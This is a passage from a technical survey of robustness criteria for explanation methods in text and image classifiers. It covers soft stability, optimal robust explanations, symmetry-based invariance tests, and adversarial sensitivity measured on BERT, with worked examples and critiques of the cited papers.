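$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)\big]$$

The set $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every mask that adds at most $r$ words to the selection, and each of these masks is equally likely. For a text of 20 words with 5 selected and up to 2 added, there are

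$$1+15+\binom{15}{2}=121$$

masks, counting the one that adds nothing. If 6 of them change the label, the stability rate is $115/121\approx0.95$. Hard stability fails at this radius, because it allows no exceptions.

In this example one can simply try all 121 masks. For larger inputs Jin and colleagues draw masks at random and report the share that preserve the label. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, they need

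$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ this is 150, and it does not depend on the length of the text or the number of possible masks. A photograph with 196 patches, of which 49 are selected, has about 550 million masks that add up to five patches, and 150 samples still suffice. Greater precision is expensive, however. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 15,000 samples. The method works with any classifier that can handle masked inputs, and it needs no smoothing.

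Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability. If they draw $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ samples (22 at the same settings) and all of them preserve the label, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of the permitted masks change it. This guarantee is much weaker than their definition of hard stability. In the example with 6 bad masks out of 121, all 22 samples would preserve the label about a third of the time. Even if all of the 150 samples they used in practice preserve the label, up to about 1.5% of the masks could still change it at the same confidence level.

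### What the stability rate averages over

The rate is an average, so it can be high even when adding one particular word always flips the label. Suppose the selection leaves out that word, "not", and nothing else causes a flip. In the 20-word text, "not" appears in 15 of the 121 masks, so the rate is 0.88. In a 200-word text with 50 words selected, it appears in only 150 of 11,326 masks, so the rate is 0.99. The same omission looks less serious in the longer text, although hard stability would fail at a radius of 1 in both.

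The word "radius" can also mislead, because it gives only the maximum number of additions. At a radius of two, 105 of the 121 masks add exactly two words, since there are many more ways to add two words than one. At large radii, most masks add far fewer than the maximum. Jin and colleagues measure rates for up to 100 added patches when 147 are hidden. Most subsets of 147 patches contain about half of them, so a random mask that adds at most 100 patches nearly always adds between 55 and 92. The rate at a radius of 100 is therefore almost identical to the rate at 147.

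Jin and colleagues mention a more conservative alternative, which is to compute a separate rate for each exact number of added words and report the lowest.

### Results for images and tweets

In a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to recognise the turtle, but adding three more patches changed the label to "coral reef". Even similar-looking explanations can differ in stability. In another example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP selected similar parts of the same photograph, and with up to two patches added, LIME's selection had a stability rate of 0.37 and SHAP's had 0.76.

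The main experiments covered 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets. Jin and colleagues took the top 25% of features from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MFABA, a more recent gradient method, and added random selections for comparison. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four methods beat random selection. With RoBERTa on tweets, the methods differed less clearly.

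The tweets' short length may be one reason. Tweets in the emotion collection average 28 tokens, so a quarter is only 7 tokens, and adding a few more reveals much of the text regardless of which tokens came first. For tweets too short for a given radius, Jin and colleagues reused the last rate they had measured, so the results at large radii partly repeat those at smaller ones.

The draft reports that soft stability reaches radii up to two orders of magnitude larger than hard stability for the vision transformer, largely because soft stability is a weaker requirement. For the smoothing method, the draft plots the share of explanations that are hard-stable, meaning that no addition within the radius can change the label. For soft stability, it plots the average share of additions that preserve the label. An average of 0.9 could come from explanations that each fail for a tenth of the additions,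 and none of those explanations would be hard-stable.

### Mild smoothing

Soft stability does not require smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate. The effect was largest for the two ResNets they tested, and larger for RoBERTa than for the vision transformer. According to the draft, more smoothing did not always increase stability. At $\lambda=0.5$, smoothing lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points for the vision transformer and 11 for RoBERTa, losses that are mild only compared with those at $\lambda=0.25$.

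They also offer a theoretical reason. When an argument guarantees a stability rate of at least $1-Q/\gamma$ for the original model, the same argument guarantees at least $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$ for the smoothed one. Here $\gamma$ is the distance from the model's score to the point where the label changes, and $Q$ measures how strongly the added words can affect the score. With $\lambda=0.8$, a guaranteed rate of 0.80 becomes 0.84.

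In the proof, the model's score is a sum of contributions from single words, pairs of words, and larger groups. Smoothing multiplies the contribution of a group of $m$ words by $\lambda^m$, because the random mask has to keep all $m$ words. The contributions of larger groups therefore shrink the most.

The next step calculates how the score changes when words join the selection, but it mistakenly counts only groups made up entirely of added words. Suppose a sentiment model gives a score of 0.5 to a blank text, 0.5 to "not", 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "not good". If "good" is already selected, adding "not" lowers the score by 0.8. The whole effect comes from the pair, which contains a selected word, so the printed formula gives a change of zero. Including groups that mix added and selected words makes $Q$ larger, but smoothing still shrinks every term by at least a factor of $\lambda$, so a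 corrected version of the theorem holds.

A second limitation, which is harder to repair, is that the theorem holds $\gamma$ constant, although smoothing usually changes it. For example, if a model adds up one number per word and chooses the label by the sign of the total, smoothing multiplies every total by $\lambda$ but changes no signs, so the stability rate stays the same. The guaranteed minimum rises only if we ignore that the distance to the boundary has shrunk by the same factor. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that mild smoothing helps.

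### The cheapest words that fix the prediction

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, had earlier approached sufficiency from another direction. Instead of hiding the unselected words, they let them change. An optimal robust explanation is the cheapest set of words $E$ that fixes the prediction whatever permitted replacements the other words undergo:

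$$\min_{E}\sum_{w\in E}C(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x')=M(x)\ \text{ for all }x'\in\mathcal{B}_E(t)$$

Here $C(w)$ is the cost of including word $w$, $M$ is the classifier, and $\mathcal{B}_E(t)$ contains every version of the text $t$ in which the words in $E$ stay the same and the others vary within set limits. If every word costs the same, the result is the shortest sufficient explanation.

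The explanation depends heavily on how far the other words can change. If they could become anything, it would usually have to include the whole text. Even when each embedding could move by only 0.1, the explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" contained every word. In most of their experiments, La Malfa and colleagues instead let each word vary within the smallest box around its nearest neighbours in the embedding. They found the number of neighbours easier to interpret and tune than a radius, and verification was faster. However, this method again needs a distance in meaning, which the tests with masks avoid, and the boxes contain many points that match no word.

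One of their two algorithms builds an explanation from attacks that flip the label. Suppose one attack changes "not" and "dreadful", and another changes "dreadful" and "film". Any sufficient explanation must contain at least one word from each attack, and "dreadful" alone is the smallest choice. A verification program then tries to prove that the label holds as long as "dreadful" is fixed. If it finds a new attack that changes only "not", the explanation must also include "not", and the process repeats. When the program finds no further attack, the explanation is provably both sufficient and as small as possible.

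La Malfa and colleagues compared the results with Anchor, which looks for words that preserve the label in nearly all randomly altered copies of the text. They used small networks trained on film reviews (SST) and tweets:

| Network and texts | Anchor's average precision | Provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
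| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Precision is the share of random alterations that preserve the label. Almost all of Anchor's explanations passed this average-case test, but almost all failed the worst-case one. An explanation with a stability rate close to 1 may therefore still fail in the worst case, though some of the failures found may lie at points in the boxes that correspond to no real text. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchor is not claimed to provide worst-case robustness, and they use their algorithm to find the fewest words that must be added to an explanation to make it robust.

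The same method can test whether a decision depends on words that should not matter. If no sufficient explanation exists without a protected word, then changing the protected words alone can flip the label. For two reviews, one of an Austin Powers film and one of *Frida*, every sufficient explanation included proper names. For the *Frida* review, however, the box covered the 375 nearest neighbours of each word. If the neighbours of a name include words such as "awful", a changed label is not a sign of bias.

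This kind of proof is feasible only for tiny models. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than RoBERTa, and took inputs of at most 100 words, with five numbers per embedding. Raising the permitted change in each embedding from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the faster algorithm's reported time from about 8 seconds to 42 minutes per explanation.

### Selections that pass too easily

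Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that selects every word is perfectly stable, because there are no words left to add. Likewise, a constant attribution passes every continuity test. In the draft, larger selections did have higher stability rates. Two methods are therefore comparable only if they select the same number of words. Jin and colleagues meet this condition by taking the top 25% of features from every method. They call this choice standard but acknowledge that the results depend on it. Optimal robust explanations avoid the problem by searching for the set of words that minimizes a chosen objective.

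Short selections can also pass the test without explaining the prediction. Incremental stability and the stability rate compare the label after adding words with the label of the selection, not with that of the full text. Suppose a model labels a review positive, but an explanation selects only "the", "was" and "of", which the model labels negative by default. Adding two more uninformative words will rarely change that label, so the explanation gets a high stability rate even though its label differs from the review's. The test is therefore meaningful only together with a consistency check, which tests whether the selection alone gets the same label as the full text.

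### Incomplete sentences

Like removal tests, these tests give the model incomplete sentences, so a changed label may reflect how the model handles fragments rather than a gap in the explanation. Jin and colleagues suggest that transformers handle masking better than ResNets because transformers are trained with random masking. They also list the choice of how to hide features as a limitation of soft stability.

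Text poses a further difficulty because a readable fragment can mean something different from the full text. For example, an explanation might select "superb" from the review "Not perfect, but superb". Adding "not" produces "not superb", which a good model should classify as negative, although the full review is positive. The explanation then fails the test because the model handles negation correctly.

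Xue and colleagues justify the test by arguing that showing more of the input should strengthen the evidence for the prediction. This is plausible for patches of a photograph, since a visible fin remains a fin when more of the picture appears, but it is often false for words. Using masks avoids the need to measure distances in meaning, although the meaning of the text still changes from one mask to the next.

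### Similar texts with different explanations

None of these criteria compares the explanations of two inputs. In the review "The plot was good. The cast was superb.", either "good" or "superb" alone might be enough to guarantee a positive label. An explanation method could select "good" for this review and "superb" for a copy that says "story" instead of "plot". Both selections could be fully stable in the sense of Xue and colleagues, even though a harmless edit changed the explanation completely. Optimal robust explanations have the same gap, because a text can have several optimal sets of words and any of them satisfies the definition.

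The test measures something closer to faithfulness than stability, since it checks whether the selected words are enough to produce the model's output. Xue and colleagues compare incremental stability to tests that add features step by step and record how the output changes.

Random deletion can also support guarantees about explanations themselves. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies it to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour by running the network on a set of examples. The method abstains on components it cannot certify, and guarantees that the rest of the circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the set of examples. This guarantee does cover small changes to the explanation method's input, but that input is a whole dataset rather than a single text.

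## Criteria that do not depend on small changes

To store a molecule as a graph, a program has to number its atoms. The numbering is arbitrary, and a suitable neural network gives the same output for every numbering. Renumbering can change most of the entries in the input, so two versions of the same molecule may be far apart by any ordinary distance measure. Their explanations should still agree. If the network relies on a particular nitrogen atom, the attribution should highlight that atom whatever its number is.

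Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, test whether explanations respect a model's symmetries, which are transformations of the input that provably never change the output. An explanation is invariant if it stays the same under the transformation, and equivariant if it transforms along with the input. Attributions should be equivariant, so if a heartbeat recording shifts by ten time steps, the highlighted part should shift with it. A list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction should be invariant, because the shift does not affect which examples those are.

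The two scores average over the set $G$ of all the symmetries, including the one that leaves the input as it is:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(\phi,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[\phi(gx),\,\phi(x)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(\phi,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[\phi(gx),\,g\,\phi(x)\big]$$

Here $gx$ is the transformed input, $g\,\phi(x)$ is the original explanation after the same transformation, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. A perfect score is 1. Some sets of symmetries are too large to check in full. For example, 1,000 points have more than $10^{2567}$ possible orders. In such cases Crabbé and van der Schaar average over 50 random symmetries.

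### A reordered pair

The model that returns the smaller of two numbers has a symmetry, because swapping the numbers never changes the result. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the attribution $(1,0)$ for the input $(1,3)$ and $(0,1)$ for the input $(3,1)$. Swapping the inputs swaps their attributions, so the equivariance score is 1.

The same holds for $(1,1.01)$ and $(1.01,1)$. The Lipschitz condition penalises Integrated Gradients for moving all the credit from one number to the other between these inputs, while the symmetry test requires it to do so. The Shapley values, which give each number one half, also score 1 on the symmetry test, so the test does not show which method is better.

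An asymmetric baseline breaks the agreement. With a baseline of $(0,2)$, Integrated Gradients still gives $(1,0)$ for $(1,3)$, but for $(3,1)$ it gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ instead of $(0,1)$. The cosine similarity between $(1.5,-0.5)$ and $(0,1)$ is −0.32. Averaging this with the similarity of 1 for the unchanged input gives an equivariance score of 0.34.

This failure is stronger evidence against the method than a failed continuity test, because under a symmetry the model behaves around the transformed input exactly as it does around the original. For example, replacing the nitrogen atom with carbon has the same effect however the atoms are numbered, so if an attribution depends on the numbering, the method is at fault.

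### Which methods pass

Gradient saliency passes automatically if the transformation only rearranges the features. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion also pass if the rearrangement leaves the baseline unchanged, as it always does for a baseline of zeros. Rotations can be harder because they mix features. The model $x_1^2+x_2^2$ depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the input does not change the output. Gradient times input gives $(2,0)$ at $(1,0)$. If the input rotates by 30 degrees, the attribution becomes $(1.5,0.5)$, so its direction changes by only 18 degrees.

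Crabbé and van der Schaar tested methods on several kinds of data, with models designed for each symmetry:

| Data | Model | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Convolutional network | Shifting in time, with the end wrapping round to the start |
| Molecules | Graph network | Renumbering the atoms |
| Objects as clouds of 1,000 points | Deep Set, a network for unordered sets | Reordering the points |
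| Film reviews | Classifier that only counts words | Shuffling the words |
| Pictures of clothes | Convolutional network | Shifting the picture |
| Colour photographs | Convolutional network, only approximately symmetric | Rotating and reflecting |

The results agreed with the proofs. Among attribution methods, only Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation failed consistently. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients and random baselines, and Feature Permutation replaces a feature's value with one from another example. In five pictures of clothes chosen to illustrate the problem, Gradient SHAP's maps before and after a shift had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.21.

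Some of the gap between the score and 1 is probably sampling noise. If the method draws baselines from a distribution that the symmetry leaves unchanged, the average over infinitely many baselines is equivariant, so drawing more baselines would bring the score closer to 1.

Methods that rank training examples by the model's loss, such as influence functions, are always invariant because the loss depends on the input only through the output. For methods that compare examples by the values inside the network, invariance depends on the layer used. In a test with photographs, one such method had an invariance of 0.98 at a late layer and 0.64 at an early one. The attribution methods in the same test had equivariance scores of 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP.

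The symmetry test measures something different from max-sensitivity. On heartbeat recordings, explanations that were more sensitive to small changes tended to be less equivariant, but the correlation ranged from −0.62 for Integrated Gradients to only −0.23 for leaving out one feature at a time.

Averaging can repair a method that fails. If the explanation should be invariant, one can average it over all the transformed inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this for classifiers that detect concepts inside a network, and their invariance reached 1 once the average covered every symmetry. For attributions, one has to undo each transformation before averaging:

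$$\phi_G(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}\phi(gx)$$

Without this step, averaging an equivariant attribution over all shifts of a heartbeat recording would give every time step the same score.

### Models that are almost symmetric

Many models have only approximate symmetries. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studies transformers that learn approximately invariant predictions from transformed copies of their training data. Such a model may give nearly the same output for a picture and its mirror image, but its gradients may not match. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but the gradient by up to 10.

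Crabbé and van der Schaar found that, during training, a network's predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. They therefore warn against assuming that a method that passes the test on an exactly symmetric model will also pass on an approximately symmetric one. A low score on an approximately symmetric model also doesn't show that the method is at fault, because the model's own gradients are not equivariant.

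The effect depends on the method. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend layer-wise relevance propagation to many kinds of vision transformer. They prove that their maps are equivariant if every layer of the model respects the transformation. Swin-T, a widely used vision transformer, does not meet this condition because it divides the image into windows at fixed positions. When the researchers shifted images by whole windows, the relevance maps from their method still had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

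*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead trains the model so that its attributions move with the image. This may help a developer, but an auditor has to explain the model as it is.

### Why text has few symmetries

Graphs, sets and time series suit this test because developers can build the symmetry into the model. Ordinary tables do not, since swapping someone's age with their income produces a different record. Word order matters in text. The film-review classifier was symmetric only because it ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Language models normally take word order into account, so shuffling the words can change their output.

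A paraphrase is not a symmetry. People may consider two sentences equivalent, but nothing in the model's design guarantees the same output for both. Even if the outputs match, the model may behave differently on inputs close to each sentence. No fixed rule maps the attribution for one sentence onto the other, whereas renumbering a molecule's atoms gives a list that matches each old number to its new one.

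Preprocessing creates some exact symmetries in text. If a program converts all letters to lower case, "Film" and "film" are the same input to the model. A test on such pairs is almost trivial, because any explanation method that works on the processed text and uses no random sampling will pass.

A perfect symmetry score is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A constant attribution gets one, and so does a program that highlights the brightest pixels without using the model, because those pixels move with the picture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an existing check that would catch both, which is to randomise the model's weights. An explanation that stays the same afterwards explains nothing about the model.

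### Edits that change the prediction

The other proposal was designed for text and applies when the output does change. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the assumption behind many stability tests, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Stability tests use one half of this assumption: if the prediction stays the same, the explanation should too. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use the other half. If a small adversarial edit changes the model's answer, the explanation should also change, and they call how much it changes adversarial sensitivity.

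The two criteria do not contradict each other, because one applies when the label stays the same and the other when it flips. They can use nearly the same search, although *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that an attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the label flips, while an attack on an explanation has no natural end point.

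Manna and Sett make three kinds of edit:

- **Words.** The attack ranks the words by how much removing each one affects the prediction. Starting at the top, it tries 50 similar words for each and keeps the most damaging, until the label flips.
- **Characters.** The attack works in the same way but misspells the words, within a limit on the number of character edits.
- **Names and numbers.** The attack changes details such as people, places and quantities, which should not affect the label.

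For the first two, a sentence encoder rejects edits that change the text too much. All three require the model to give its new label a probability of at least 70%, which excludes texts that are hard for the model to classify.

Manna and Sett rank the words in each explanation by importance and compare the rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that allows ties and missing words. They turn this correlation into a distance in the same way as Ivankay and colleagues, so unrelated rankings score 0.5 and opposite ones score 1. They reject rank-biased overlap because it requires someone to choose how much weight to give the top of the list.

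### Which explanations changed

The experiments covered six explanation methods on DistilBERT and BERT. The table shows the average distances for BERT on film reviews (SST-2) and news (AG News), and the last column gives the scores from a removal test on SST-2. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | SST-2: words | SST-2: characters | SST-2: names | AG News: words | AG News: characters | AG News: names | SST-2: removal |
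|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

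LIME and SHAP did well on both the sensitivity and removal tests. Gradient saliency came last on sensitivity but beat gradient times input on removal. Yin and colleagues had found gradient saliency far more stable than gradient times input for BERT on SST-2, so its rankings seem to change little whether or not the label flips.

Integrated Gradients scored close to 0.5 throughout, which is what random importance scores would get. Random scores would beat gradient saliency on this test, although they would do badly on stability. Running both tests on the same texts would identify methods whose explanations always change or never change.

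The results for names are the least reliable. BERT's reported accuracy on SST-2 is 92.43% before these edits and 99.42% after them, so the second figure is probably the share of texts that kept their label. If so, only about 6 sentences in 1,000 changed label. A third dataset, of tweets, gave similar results to SST-2, but BERT was only 54% accurate on its two labels.

### When a large change means little

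The distances between explanations may depend more on plus and minus signs than on how the model reaches its prediction. Suppose a sentiment model adds up one number per word to get the log-odds of a positive review. "Superb" contributes 2, "film" 0.5 and "slow" −1.5, so the total is 1 and the probability of a positive label is 73%. An attack replaces "film" with "flick", which contributes −1.4 because of a quirk in the training data. The total falls to −0.9, and the probability of a negative label is 71%.

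All the signs in an attribution for the predicted class then reverse. The order is "superb", "film", "slow" before the edit and "slow", "flick", "superb" after it. If "flick" takes the place of "film" in the comparison, the distance is 1, a perfect score, even though both explanations are correct and the model treats "superb" and "slow" exactly as before. With absolute values, the order is "superb", "slow", "film" before the edit and "superb", "slow", "flick" after it, so the distance is 0.

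Gradient saliency's low score is probably due in large part to its use of absolute values, which cannot change sign. According to its documentation, Captum, a library of explanation methods, returns absolute values from its saliency function by default. Manna and Sett used the default settings of ferret, a toolkit that imports this function. The sign reversal in other methods would also explain why so many distances on SST-2 are well above 0.5, and why every method except gradient saliency scored lower on AG News. AG News has four classes, so evidence against one class is not automatically evidence for the new label.

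Explaining the same class before and after the edit would remove the effect of the signs. But in the example, the words would then keep their order, so a correct explanation would get a distance of 0. Manna and Sett present their test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. The example shows that it is not strictly necessary either, at least when the test compares only rankings. A label can flip because one word pushed the total past a threshold, without any wider change in the model's reasoning.

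An explanation can also change and still be wrong. If a misspelling of "superb" flips the label, a method might highlight "plot" before the edit and "cast" after it, although neither word affected the model. The distance between the two explanations would be large, so the test would count this as a success. It doesn't check whether the explanation points to the edited word, whereas a contrastivity test at least checks which words the explanation treats as important.

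Finally, the test needs a model that small edits can fool. The word attack cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 92% to 11%, so Manna and Sett had plenty of examples. With a model that is harder to fool, the few successful attacks may come from unusual texts, and the average distance would then be a poor guide to explanations of ordinary ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests that put misleading hints in a prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions them. The hints mislead newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.
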